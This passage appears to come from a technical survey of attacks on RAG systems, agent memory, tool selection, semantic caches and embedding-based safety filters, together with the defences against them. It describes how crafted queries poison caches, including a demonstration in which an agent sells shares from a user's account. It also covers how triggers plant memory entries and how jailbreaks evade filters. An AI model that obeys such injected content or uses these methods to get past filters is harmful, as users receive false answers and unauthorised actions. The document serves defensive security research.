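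Models differ more in their susceptibility to injected instructions than in their susceptibility to false statements. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' test, the injected instruction succeeded 94 percent of the time on GPT-5.2 and 37 percent on DeepSeek-V4-flash. Success in these experiments meant only that the model gave a wrong answer. A model that can send messages or change files can do much more harm if it obeys such an instruction.

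### Poisoned memories and tool selection

Agents often write their own search queries, which can make an attack aimed at a user's question less reliable. Zou and colleagues tested an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching. Their planted texts succeeded on 72, 58 and 52 percent of questions from the three benchmarks, compared with 97, 99 and 91 percent for the ordinary system, probably because the agent shortened or split the questions, so its queries matched the planted texts less closely.

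Agents also search more often, which helps the attacker. If each search independently had a 5 percent chance of returning a planted text, an agent that made 20 searches would retrieve at least one with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. Searches within one task tend to be about the same subject, so they aren't independent. This would concentrate the risk in certain tasks and lower the chance that any given task is affected.

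An attacker who targets an agent's memory must also get the planted note into the memory store. The note can then influence later sessions, including ones in which the agent reads nothing new from the attacker. *Cordon-MAS* credits AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, with showing that poisoned memories and knowledge bases expose multi-agent systems to new attacks.

AgentPoison depends on a trigger, which is text that appears in both the planted entry and the user's request. Ben-Tov and Sharif explain that the trigger moves both embeddings into an otherwise empty region. Almost no other entries then compete with the planted one to be retrieved, for the same reason that vectors placed in gaps become hubs. An attacker who can't influence the wording of requests can't rely on this method. According to Yang and colleagues, later attacks on RAG loosened the requirement by using triggers that depend on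 a request's meaning or on a controversial topic instead of fixed words.

Tool descriptions are also documents in a searched collection, and whoever publishes a tool usually writes its description. A dishonest publisher needs a description that ranks among the top few for a request and then leads the model to choose that tool over the others. The ranking step can go wrong. Gupta and colleagues replaced real requests with meaningless strings, and the search still ranked the same tool first. Because they changed the requests and not the descriptions, this is only indirect evidence about dishonest descriptions.

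The model's own knowledge helps less here than with public facts, because its only information about an unfamiliar tool may be the tool's description. Competing candidates also protect the user less. A model can compare five passages in a single answer, but an agent that needs to convert a currency will normally call only one converter, and whoever runs that converter receives any data the agent sends with the request.

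## Semantic caches that return another question's answer

A planted entry in a semantic cache only has to match a user's question, because the cache returns the stored answer without running the model. It doesn't have to compete with genuine passages and then influence a language model's output, as a planted document does.

### How a cache stores and reuses answers

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe GPTCache, a widely used open-source cache, in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*. GPTCache embeds the incoming question and finds the stored questions with the most similar vectors (five in their set-up). A second, more accurate model then scores each one against the new question. If the best score passes a threshold (0.8 by default), the user gets that entry's answer. The caches that Amazon (AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Alibaba offer cloud customers are simpler and rely on a single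 embedding model.

GPTCache keeps 1,000 entries by default and drops the oldest when it is full. vLLM Semantic Router, another open-source program, has the same default limit and also deletes entries after an hour. Cloudflare (2026) lets customers of its AI Search service clear cached answers on demand and choose how long they last, giving six days as an example. Alibaba Cloud recommends a similarity threshold of 0.8 or 0.9.

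Caches also differ in which text they compare. By default, Alibaba's gateway software Higress uses only the last question in a conversation as the cache key, the text it embeds and compares, according to its *AI 缓存* documentation. Two customers who ask "How much does it cost?" about different products could then get the same answer, even though the embedding model has made no mistake.

A cache stores the model's answer to any question it can't match to an earlier one, so anyone who can ask a question can add an entry. An attacker therefore doesn't need write access to a document collection. However, the attacker's query must make the language model write the harmful answer, and the query's vector must be close enough to the vectors of other people's questions for the cache to return that answer to them.

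A poisoned cache can be worse than a poisoned collection because no model reads the stored answer before the cache returns it. In the RAG tests described earlier, GPT-5.2 rejected most false updates when told to use its own knowledge. That instruction would make no difference with a cache, which also returns the false answer without any genuine passages beside it. Some agents cache tool calls, which the software then carries out. However, the attacker has to share a cache with the victims, and each poisoned entry affects only questions close to its own and lasts only until the cache removes it.

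### Is a cache key a fuzzy hash?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, argue that the weakness is inherent in the design. They compare cache keys with the output of a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short key. In a good cryptographic hash, changing one bit of the input flips each bit of the output with a probability of one half. This is called the avalanche effect. It means that someone looking for a second input with the same key, a collision, can't tell whether a change has brought them any closer. The argument has four steps:

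1. A semantic cache treats two questions as having the same key if their similarity reaches the threshold, so its key is a "fuzzy hash", which gives similar inputs the same key.
2. The cache is useful only if different wordings of the same question collide.
3. Resistance to collisions requires the avalanche effect, in which even similar inputs get very different keys.
4. A useful semantic cache is therefore inherently vulnerable to deliberate collisions.

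The first step, an analogy to hash keys, is inexact. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9, two questions match if the angle between their vectors is at most about 26 degrees. If three questions' vectors lie at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, the second matches both of the others, but the first and third don't match each other. With real hash keys, if the second matched both of the others, all three would match. This difference doesn't weaken the argument much, since an attacker needs only one match.

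The third step is more doubtful. A cache needs collisions between questions with the same answer, but an attacker needs them between questions with different answers. A function that gave one key to all questions with the same answer, and unrelated keys to all others, would make a cache both useful and secure against this attack. Embeddings instead produce similarity scores that rise gradually as a text gets closer to its target, so an attacker can use the scores to guide a search. The argument is a good reason to expect that attackers can find collisions in current caches, but it doesn't prove that every useful cache must be vulnerable.

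Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on false hits. Let P(hit) be the share of queries that match a stored entry, and P(valid) the share for which the stored answer would be correct. The correct hits can't outnumber the queries for which a correct hit is possible, so at least P(hit) − P(valid) of all queries get a wrong answer. As a share of the hits, this is

P(wrong, given a hit) ≥ 1 − P(valid) / P(hit)

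If 30 percent of queries hit the cache and the stored answer would be right for 24 percent of all queries, the bound is 1 − 0.24/0.30 = 0.20. Of 1,000 queries, 300 hit and at most 240 of those can be correct, so at least 60 hits return wrong answers.

Once P(valid) reaches P(hit), the bound is zero or negative and gives no information. With P(valid) at 0.45 and P(hit) at 0.30, every hit could be right or every hit could be wrong. The proof doesn't depend on embeddings, so the bound would also hold for a cache that returned answers at random. The bound describes the errors in a given stream of traffic and doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to find a colliding query.

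### What the attacks achieved

Wu, Wang and colleagues gave their attacker an ordinary user's access. Each crafted query combined a target question with text that led the language model to give a different answer. They made 500 attempts on each kind of cache, with randomly chosen targets and 1,000 other questions in the cache. An attempt succeeded if a language model judged that the cache then answered the target question the way the attacker wanted.

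Zhang, Liu and colleagues took 50 ordinary questions and paired each with a malicious instruction on another subject. They then used a freely available embedding model, different from the cache's, to find extra text that moved the instruction's vector close to the question's. Their hit rate measures how often the cache reused the planted entry for the ordinary question.

| Cache | Attack success, Wu, Wang and colleagues (%) | Hit rate, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (%) |
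|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 88 | 87 |
| AWS | 82 | 81 |
| Azure | 89 | 88 |
| Alibaba | 87 | not tested |

The figures in the two columns are close but measure different things. In the second study, the malicious instruction took effect for 81 percent of the questions on GPTCache. This is slightly below the hit rate because the language model sometimes refused to follow the instruction when the attacker planted the entry. With only 50 questions, sampling error alone is about 11 points either way. A simpler search reached hit rates of only 12 and 15 percent on the two cloud services.

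For the cloud tests, Wu, Wang and colleagues set up their own applications and were the only users. The results show that an attacker can fool these caches at the tested settings, but not how many real services let strangers share a cache.

The random cache contents probably also helped the attacker. A cache returns only its best match, so a genuine entry for the same question can outrank the planted one. When Wu, Wang and colleagues filled the cache with questions more similar to the target, the attack succeeded less often. The number of stored questions made little difference. A common question may therefore be harder to poison when the cache already holds a good answer to it.

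The attack also worked on rewordings of the target question. Wu, Wang and colleagues wrote 20 rewordings of each of 20 targets, and on average 95.7 percent of the rewordings returned the planted answer. The figure fell to 70.0 percent when the attacker used white-box access to fit the planted query more closely to the target, because the closer fit to one wording made the query a worse match for others.

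A third study, Wu, Ying and colleagues' *Cache Me, Catch You* (2026), simulated a customer-service chatbot. The attacker planted many cache entries about cancelling a subscription, and the researchers sent 100 other questions on that subject from a customer-support dataset. At its default settings, GPTCache returned a planted answer to 66 percent of the questions on average.

The studies differ on how much a stricter threshold helps. Wu, Wang and colleagues found little effect until the threshold passed 0.95, but in the customer-service test poisoned hits fell sharply above 0.75. This is most likely because Wu, Wang and colleagues sent the exact target question, while the customer-service test used questions worded independently of the planted ones. The embedding models also differed. A stricter threshold also reduced ordinary hits in the customer-service test.

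Adding retrieved documents to the cache key made collisions easier. Wu, Ying and colleagues placed three retrieved conversations in front of each question before the cache embedded it. Similar questions tended to retrieve the same conversations, so most of their combined text was identical, and the average similarity between planted and ordinary queries rose from about 0.77 to 0.83. But the language model gave the attacker's answer less often, perhaps because the retrieved conversations contradicted that answer when the model was first writing its response.

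Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured transfer by making queries for each of four small embedding models and trying them on the others. The queries hit more than 92 percent of the time on the model they were made for. The hit rate was about 79 to 87 percent between E5 and BGE and between MiniLM and GTE, and about 50 to 60 percent for the other pairs. By contrast, nonsense passages made for one retrieval model rarely worked on another. A cache is probably easier to attack because the crafted text only needs to pass a fixed threshold for one known question, rather than outrank millions of passages. Hiding the name of the embedding model therefore gives a cache only limited protection.

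The same researchers also attacked agents that reuse stored tool calls. The attack reduced how often the agents chose the right tool from 93 to 9 percent of tasks. In a single demonstration with a trading agent, the attacker planted a cache entry containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user asked about market news, the cache returned that entry and the agent placed the order from the user's account.

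### Expiry times and the vendors' responses

A poisoned entry does no harm after it expires. Wu, Wang and colleagues report that Alibaba's cache deletes entries after ten seconds by default, and they used this setting for all three cloud services. But they estimate that an attacker could keep one entry in place for a day for about $0.90 by replanting it each time it expired. This would take about 8,600 queries, and an operator watching for repetition might notice them unless the attacker spread them over many accounts.

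The ten-second figure appears to be a misreading. In Higress's documentation, 10,000 milliseconds is how long the software waits for the cache service to respond. The lifetime of an entry is a separate setting that defaults to 0, which means entries never expire. With that default, an attacker who succeeded once would not need to plant the entry again unless something else removed it, such as the operator clearing the cache.

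Very short lifetimes also remove most of a cache's value. If people ask a question once a minute on average, at random times, the chance that someone repeats it within ten seconds is 1 − e^(−10/60), or about 15 percent, whereas a repeat within an hour is almost certain.

Alibaba confirmed to Wu, Wang and colleagues that the risk exists and said it would add a clear warning to its cache plug-in's documentation. The plug-in's Chinese reference page covers the settings but not poisoning. AWS and Azure acknowledged the report and said they were still investigating. GPTCache accepted a patch from Wu, Ying and colleagues that lets operators have a language model check each hit before the user sees it.

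### When a stored answer is valid

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines cache-hit validity as whether the stored answer fully satisfies the new query, including the facts it asks for and any constraints or instructions. A cache should check this but instead compares the new question with the stored one. If both questions ask for the highest mountain in the Alps and the stored answer is the Matterhorn, their similarity is 1, but the hit is invalid because the answer should be Mont Blanc.

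Invalid hits are common even without an attacker. Zhang, Yao and colleagues replayed three sets of prompts from the benchmarks of a cache called vCache, using an E5 embedding model and a similarity threshold of 0.90. They counted a hit as valid if the benchmark grouped the two prompts as equivalent. Only 15.8 percent of hits were valid for chatbot prompts, 14.2 percent for search queries and 53.3 percent for classification tasks. A threshold of 0.90 is loose for E5 models because they tend to give even unrelated texts high similarity scores.

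Zhang, Yao and colleagues use information theory to explain why a better way of comparing embeddings may not solve the problem. Let X be the text of the stored question, the new question and the stored answer, let Z be the embeddings of the two questions, and let Y record whether the hit is valid. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about validity. Since the software computes Z from X,

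I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X | Z)

where the last term is the information about validity that remains in the text once the embeddings are known. If that term is positive, no method that looks only at the embeddings can recover the missing part. In an extreme case, half of all hits are valid, the text always shows which ones, and the embeddings are the same for valid and invalid hits. The text then carries one bit of information about validity and the embeddings carry none.

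The equation is correct, but it doesn't determine how much information real embeddings lose. As calculated earlier, the sphere has room for far more distinct texts than people will ever write, so a vector could in principle identify its question without losing any information. Even then, practical methods might not be able to use that information.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to recognise invalid hits and trying them on a kind of attack not in the training data. Using the two question embeddings, a classifier blocked 61.5 percent of the poisoned hits. Adding the embedding of the stored answer raised this to 76.3 percent, and using three measures derived from the text instead raised it to 96.7 percent. They conclude that the question embeddings had lost information. The experiment shows only that their classifiers couldn't extract that information from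 the embeddings, but this is enough to justify checking the text.

### Detecting poisoned entries by deleting words

The defence that Zhang, Yao and colleagues propose relies on two conditions that a poisoned query must meet. It must contain something close to the user's question in order to match it. If the language model would have answered the plain question correctly, the query must also contain extra text to get a false answer. Deleting that extra text should bring the stored query closer to the user's question, while deleting words from an ordinary paraphrase usually moves it further away.

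When the cache stores a query k, it also embeds many shortened versions of k. When a new question q arrives, the cache computes the "deletion gain".

DG(k, q) = max cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q))

where E gives a text's embedding and the maximum is over all the shortened versions s. In one example, a stored question about when a man died had a false year attached to it. Its similarity to the user's question was 0.974, and without the year it was 0.996. The gain of 0.022 was well above the cut-off of about 0.003.

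Deleting harmless words can also raise similarity. Without "Please tell me", another stored question's similarity rose from 0.939 to 0.986, a larger gain than in the poisoned example. The defence therefore uses a second test to check whether the deleted words influenced the stored answer. It checks whether any of them appear in the answer but not in the user's question, and whether deleting those words makes the stored query less similar to the answer. "Please tell me" passed this test, but the false year failed. The cache rejects a hit only if both tests indicate poisoning. For stored questions with polite phrases or similar additions, the second test cut the false alarm rate from 48–94 percent to 6–13 percent.

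The method doesn't need to find the exact boundary between the question and the extra text. Suppose the question part alone would score γ higher than the full query, and some shortened version of the query has a vector within distance ε of the question part's. For vectors of length one, moving one by ε changes their dot product by at most ε, so the deletion gain is at least γ − ε. If γ is 0.03 and ε is 0.01, the gain is at least 0.02.

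This guarantee may not cover many real cases. For one kind of attack, γ was typically 0.019, while the shortened version the method chose typically had a cosine similarity of 0.994 to the question part, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.11, far more than γ. Unless another shortened version lay much closer, the proof doesn't apply, so the main evidence for the method is experimental.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested the defence on about 800 poisoned entries from each of three attacks, with the cut-offs set so that the cache would reject 5 percent of valid hits. The defence blocked 98.2 percent of the entries made with Zhang, Liu and colleagues' method, and the share of entries that delivered a false or malicious answer fell from 91.6 to 1.4 percent. For Wu, Wang and colleagues' method, it blocked 95.6 percent, and the share fell from 80.2 to 2.6 percent. For a new attack that works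 the false answer into a fluent question of ordinary length, it blocked 82.0 percent, and the share fell from 30.0 to 0.6 percent.

These results are for one E5 model. On three other embedding models, the defence blocked between 70.5 and 79.8 percent of the new attack's entries. On a different set of questions, from Quora, it blocked 65 percent, while simply raising the similarity threshold blocked 51 percent.

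### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker can try to scatter the extra text through the question so that no single deletion removes it. When Zhang, Yao and colleagues did this, the defence blocked only 64.5 percent of the entries. But the scattered text no longer made the language model give the false answer, so the attack failed even without the defence.

A stronger attacker knew the rule and its cut-offs and saw the deletion gain of each attempt. Across 200 target questions, this attacker succeeded 26.2 percent of the time without the defence and 2.5 percent with it. The attacker often got entries accepted, but only 17 of the 1,360 accepted entries contained the false answer. The strongest attacker also knew exactly how the user would word the question. On 48 targets, the defence cut this attacker's success rate from 58.7 to 8.7 percent.

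The attacker who saw the scores had only two rounds of six attempts per question. From the first round to the second, the share of entries that the defence accepted rose from 16.2 to 22.4 percent, and the share of accepted entries with the false answer rose from 0.7 to 1.65 percent. These rates are still low, but nobody has tested how high they would go with a longer search.

The defence also relies on the cache key containing everything the attacker wrote. Zhang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can miss an attack if the key leaves out part of the conversation. Higress uses only the last question as the key by default, so an operator would have to change that setting.

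The deletion check does not fix ordinary errors either. On the chatbot prompts, where 84.2 percent of hits were invalid, it rejected 30.6 percent of all hits. Some of those were valid, so it caught only about a third of the invalid ones. On the search queries, it caught about 3 percent of the invalid hits. Most accidental mismatches have no extra text to delete, so an operator who needs correct answers must handle them another way.

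### What other defences cost

Giving each user a separate cache stops one user's entries from reaching another, but it also reduces hits. If 100 employees each ask the same question once, the language model runs once with a shared cache and 100 times with separate caches. Zhang, Liu and colleagues make this argument but didn't measure how many hits are lost. A company can also give each group of users its own cache. Alibaba Cloud, for example, describes how to separate entries by customer or application in its exact-match cache. Group caches preserve more hits than individual ones, but one dishonest member can still poison the answers that the rest of the group receives.

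A secret salt is a random string that the cache adds to every question before embedding it, so that an attacker can no longer use their own copy of the embedding model to predict the cache's vectors exactly. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' test, the best version lowered the attacker's hit rate on GPTCache by 21 points but left it above 60 percent. A salt adds almost no delay, but it gives little protection when the planted query contains the user's question, because the cache adds the same string to both.

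A fluency check rejects queries to which a language model assigns a low probability. It takes less compute than having a model read every hit, but it misses the many poisoned queries that are fluent and rejects the many genuine ones that aren't. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that only about 22 percent of the queries flagged by the check were malicious.

They proposed checking the stored answer instead, by measuring how improbable it is as a reply to the user's question. This worked well in their own test, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.87. They expected it to be weaker on open-ended questions, such as which product is best. When Zhang, Yao and colleagues retested the method at a 5 percent false alarm rate, it was also weak on factual questions, probably because a reply with the wrong name can be as fluent as one with the right name.

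The table shows the percentage of poisoned entries that each method in that test blocked when set to reject 5 percent of ordinary hits, and the time each method added to a hit.

| Defence | New fluent attack | Wu, Wang and colleagues' attack | Zhang, Liu and colleagues' attack | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 24.0 | 37.2 | 95.5 | none |
| Fluency check | 4.6 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 79 ms |
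| Secret salt | 37.5 | 61.4 | 100.0 | none |
| Improbable-answer check | 40.8 | 54.6 | 47.6 | not reported |
| LaCache (writes a new answer and compares the beginnings) | 39.3 | 36.8 | 100.0 | 109 ms |
| Language model as judge | 72.3 | 69.5 | 100.0 | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion and answer tests | 82.0 | 95.6 | 98.2 | 0.02 ms |

The salt looks much better here than in the earlier test, mostly because the threshold was higher. Zhang, Liu and colleagues kept it at 0.8, while Zhang, Yao and colleagues set it as high as the 5 percent limit allowed. A higher threshold alone blocked 95.5 percent of the same kind of attack. The deletion method's short delay doesn't include the work it does in advance. For each stored question, the cache has to embed many shortened versions and keep between 11 and 104 kilobytes of extra data.

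Having a language model read each hit is the most direct form of verification, but it uses up part of the time and money that the cache was meant to save. The judge in the table voted ten times on each hit. Wu, Ying and colleagues used a small model for a similar check, which cut poisoned hits from 66 to 27 percent. They expect the check to add between 0.2 and 3 seconds. More information didn't always help the judge. When Zhang, Yao and colleagues also showed it the stored answer, its votes were unanimous against 30 percent of ordinary entries, so no setting could keep false alarms down to 5 percent.

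vCache, whose benchmarks supplied the prompts in the validity test, tackles ordinary errors directly. Schroeder and colleagues, its developers, set thresholds that trade the hit rate against the error rate, so an operator who wants fewer wrong answers has to accept fewer hits. An error rate measured on ordinary traffic doesn't limit what an attacker can do, however. A limit of 1 percent over 100,000 hits allows 1,000 wrong answers, and an attacker could concentrate all of them on one medical question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues didn't test vCache against poisoning.

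Operators can also do without similarity matching. Apache APISIX's *ai-cache* plug-in first uses a cryptographic hash to look for an identical prompt, and its semantic layer is off by default. With exact matching, an attacker can't use a different prompt to plant an answer, provided the hash covers the language model's entire input. But a user who asks "How long does delivery take?" no longer gets the answer cached for "What are your delivery times?"

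## Safety filters built on embeddings

A safety filter often makes the same kind of threshold decision as a semantic cache, but a missed match is more serious because it lets a harmful request reach the language model. In a cache, a missed match only means paying for the same answer twice.

### Three designs

The simplest filter compares each new prompt with stored attack prompts, as the phishing filter described earlier compares emails with known examples. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) points out that the operator can cover a newly discovered attack by adding it to the store, without retraining.

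*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) builds a larger system around this idea. The system compares each prompt with the three most similar stored attacks and blocks close matches. A language model then checks the remaining prompts against written summaries of attack strategies, and a later stage checks the responses. With no stored attacks, the system detected 3 percent of attacks. After it had processed about 90 hostile prompts and stored the ones it missed, it detected 80 percent. With its full set of stored attacks, it caught every attack that reused a well-known template, but only 70 to 77 percent of those from a method that keeps adapting its wording to the target model.

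A second design, the small classifier trained on labelled embeddings, keeps the embedding model "frozen", meaning that training the classifier doesn't change it.

The third design routes requests by topic, giving each one the label of the most similar stored example. *Semantic Routing Framework for Multi-Domain Telecom Intent-Based Networking* (2026) defines a router that assigns a label only if the similarity passes a threshold. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the example of "Why did you charge me twice" and "I see a duplicate payment", which would both go to the billing assistant. Routing becomes a safety measure when the operator uses it to reject requests or to choose which checks to run on them.

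### Reflex-Guard

Operators choose these designs mainly because they are fast and cheap to run. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a classifier of the second kind for systems that must respond within a tenth of a second. Its embedding model, BGE-small, has 33 million parameters and turns each prompt into 384 numbers. The classifier converts these into a harm score between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks any prompt that scores 0.25 or more. The filter runs entirely on the operator's own computers, so the operator doesn't send prompts to an outside moderation service.

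Ahmed and colleagues tried seven classifiers. The best caught 95.9 percent of harmful prompts, and 95.2 percent of the prompts it blocked were harmful. Over the whole pipeline, it took 70 milliseconds on average, and one request in a hundred took more than 460. The 37.6-millisecond delay reported alongside the detection rate in the paper's abstract is for a different classifier and covers only embedding and classification. The 70-millisecond average is far below the 255 milliseconds quoted for Llama Guard 2, a moderation model that reads the full text, but they took that number from earlier work and didn't run both systems on the same hardware.

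Some of the accuracy figures also conflict. The paper reports that none of 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027. If so, the filter would have blocked none of them, and every blocked prompt would have been harmful.

About half of the prompts in the dataset were harmful, a much higher share than in normal traffic. One of the other classifiers caught 94.7 percent of harmful prompts and blocked 5.4 percent of harmless ones. At those rates, if 1,000 of 100,000 prompts were harmful, it would block about 950 harmful prompts and 5,350 harmless ones, so 85 percent of the blocked prompts would be harmless.

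The tests used attacks already published by others, none of them designed against Reflex-Guard. Ahmed and colleagues list several things they didn't test, including paraphrased and translated attacks, conversations that become harmful over several messages, instructions hidden in documents, and attackers who know the embedding model.

### Why average accuracy says little about an attacker

Ahmed and colleagues also tried three families of known attacks. The filter caught all 60 prompts from the first family and none of the 60 from the second. It caught all 100 from the third when a separate program decoded disguised text before it was embedded, and 7 percent without that program.

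Together these results give a detection rate of 160 out of 220, or 73 percent. But an attacker doesn't have to choose among the families at random. If family i makes up a share wᵢ of the test and the filter catches a fraction rᵢ of it, then

average detection rate = Σ wᵢ rᵢ, but the attacker's best choice faces only min rᵢ

which here is zero. The researchers report that a much lower threshold would have caught the third family too. They chose that threshold after seeing the attacks, however, so the result doesn't show that it would catch the next new family.

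Detection can also get worse without anyone trying to evade the filter. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this with ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

ROC-AUC = (harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful text scores higher) / (all such pairs)

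Suppose three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless text, so ROC-AUC is 0.83. A perfect classifier gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The measure doesn't depend on any threshold, so a filter with a high ROC-AUC can still have a badly placed cut-off.

Fomin trained simple classifiers, which are closely related to embedding filters, on the internal activations of language models, using prompts from 18 datasets. Their ROC-AUC was 0.996 on new prompts from the same datasets but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Another classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with up to 96.6 percent accuracy. The classifiers may therefore have detected some attacks by recognising the dataset, since several datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts.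 Attacks also change over time, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a classifier trained once eventually becomes ineffective.

Published attacks have evaded many kinds of filters, including embedding filters. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who bypassed twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks.

### When the filter and the model read a text differently

An embedding filter classifies a text using a few hundred numbers computed from it, while the language model behind the filter processes every word. One decisive sentence may barely change the vector of a long document, yet the language model can act on that sentence alone. The filter may also receive less context than the model. If it embeds only the latest message, it misses the earlier ones, as does a cache that uses only the last question as its key. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization*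 (2026) describes an embedding classifier that covers several messages for this reason.

The opposite disagreement can also occur. A search may treat a string as a real query when a filter that checks wording would classify it as noise, as in the study of meaningless queries described earlier.

A similarity check may not measure what the operator cares about. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a railway company's assistant that rejects a question if its average cosine similarity to the retrieved passages is below 0.3, and rejects its own answer if the average is below 0.5. This is a sensible way to filter out off-topic questions. The paper says the second check should also help against invented answers, but an answer that changes one number in a safety rule would probably still be very similar to the passages, as would an answer copied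 from a planted document.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that no fast filter can work for every language model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fixed amount of computation to solve. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A harmful instruction can be hidden in a puzzle, and the puzzle can be written into a prompt that looks like an ordinary one.
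2. A language model can be built that has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction.
3. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish these prompts from harmless ones.

The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist and that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide the puzzle among them. It shows that such language models are possible, but not that current ones behave this way. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, citing a 2016 theft of over 60 million dollars from programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

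An operator could avoid the theorem by using a filter as powerful as the language model, but that filter would need as much compute as the model, and someone would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. The theorem applies to every filter that needs much less compute than the model, including those that read the full text, so it isn't a reason to prefer a full-text filter to an embedding filter.

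### When the embeddings change

A classifier trained on frozen embeddings works only while the embedding model keeps placing texts where it did during training. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen models. They then simulated a change in the embedding model by adding random noise to the test embeddings, without retraining the classifier. ROC-AUC fell from about 85 percent to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72 percent of its errors with a confidence above 0.8, so an operator who monitored only confidence could easily miss the failure.

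The paper describes the noise as a shift of about 1 degree, but the formulas in its appendix imply a much larger one. They scale each embedding to length one, add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate, and scale the result back to length one. With 896 coordinates, the noise has a typical length of

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

and is almost perpendicular to the embedding. The angle between the old and new vectors is therefore about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. A typical coordinate of the original vector is only 1/√896 ≈ 0.033, so noise of 0.02 is more than half as large. It is much less surprising that a classifier fails after a change of this size.

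The 1-degree figure does fit another of the paper's tests, which moved every embedding by 0.02 in the same direction. Sahoo and colleagues report that larger shifts of this kind also lowered ROC-AUC to around 50 percent, which is hard to reconcile with their formulas. Adding the same vector to every embedding changes all of a linear classifier's scores by the same amount. This can push texts across a threshold but doesn't change their ranking, and ROC-AUC depends only on the ranking. Scaling the vectors back to length one should change the ranking only slightly.

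They also found toxic comments harder to separate in the embeddings of an instruction-tuned model than in those of a base model, and they attribute this to the tuning. But the tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model 0.6 billion, so the size difference could also explain it.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that simulated noise differs from a real model update. An update moves the embeddings of related texts in related ways, and they didn't measure how far. Downloaded weights don't change until the operator replaces them, but a company that sells embeddings could change its model without the operator's knowledge. If the operator switches to an unrelated model, the classifier has to be retrained anyway, because its old weights don't apply to the new coordinates. The paper's advice to retrain the classifier after every update and test it on labelled examples is sound even if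 the 1-degree claim is wrong.

Drift affects every text and isn't aimed at the classifier's boundary, whereas an attacker alters only one text and aims its embedding at the boundary. In 896 dimensions, a random change typically moves a linear classifier's score only about a thirtieth as much as a change of the same length aimed straight at the boundary. Noise of length 0.60 therefore affects the score about as much as an aimed change of 0.02, or about 1 degree. A filter that tolerates random noise may still be vulnerable to an attacker, although the attacker needs a usable text that produces the aimed change, and there may not be one.

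### Comparison with models that read the full text

Akinrele and Gowda (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. They trained a simple classifier on frozen embeddings from BGE-small, the embedding model used in Reflex-Guard, and fine-tuned two older language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on the same 694 prompts. The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector caught when it was allowed to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts.

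| Test prompts | Frozen embeddings | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 51 | 55 | 74 |
| Harmful requests from new sources | 19 | 44 | 34 |
| Standard prompt injections | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Injections among harmless prompts with suspicious wording | 1 | 11 | 35 |

The full-text models did better on every test, but none of the detectors did well on new data. The training set was small, and DeBERTa's result in the last row varied widely between training runs.

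On the standard injections, the best classifier depended on the measure. The embedding classifier had the highest F1 score, averaged over harmful and harmless prompts (0.72, against 0.64 for both full-text models). Its threshold, chosen on the original data, evidently carried over better to the new prompts. RoBERTa ranked the prompts more accurately, with a ROC-AUC of 0.84 against the embedding classifier's 0.80.

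RoBERTa and DeBERTa also turn a text into vectors before they classify it. Fine-tuning can change which distinctions those vectors preserve, while a frozen embedding model keeps the distinctions it learned in its original training.

An older result favors embeddings: *GuardNet* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Galinkin and Sablotny of NVIDIA, in which an embedding-based classifier reached an F1 score of 0.96 on a set of jailbreaks, compared with 0.30 for Meta's PromptGuard, which reads the full text. It also cites a 2026 classifier that uses short sequences of letters instead of embeddings and scored 0.92, compared with 0.59 for PromptGuard's successor. The advantage in such comparisons may come more from training on data similar to the test data than from using embeddings.

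Larger moderation models also miss many attacks. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard caught 97 percent of openly harmful requests but only 29 percent of jailbreaks and 27 percent of instructions hidden in other content. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) found that one automated attack still succeeded more than half the time when OpenAI's moderation service or Llama Guard 3 screened the prompts.

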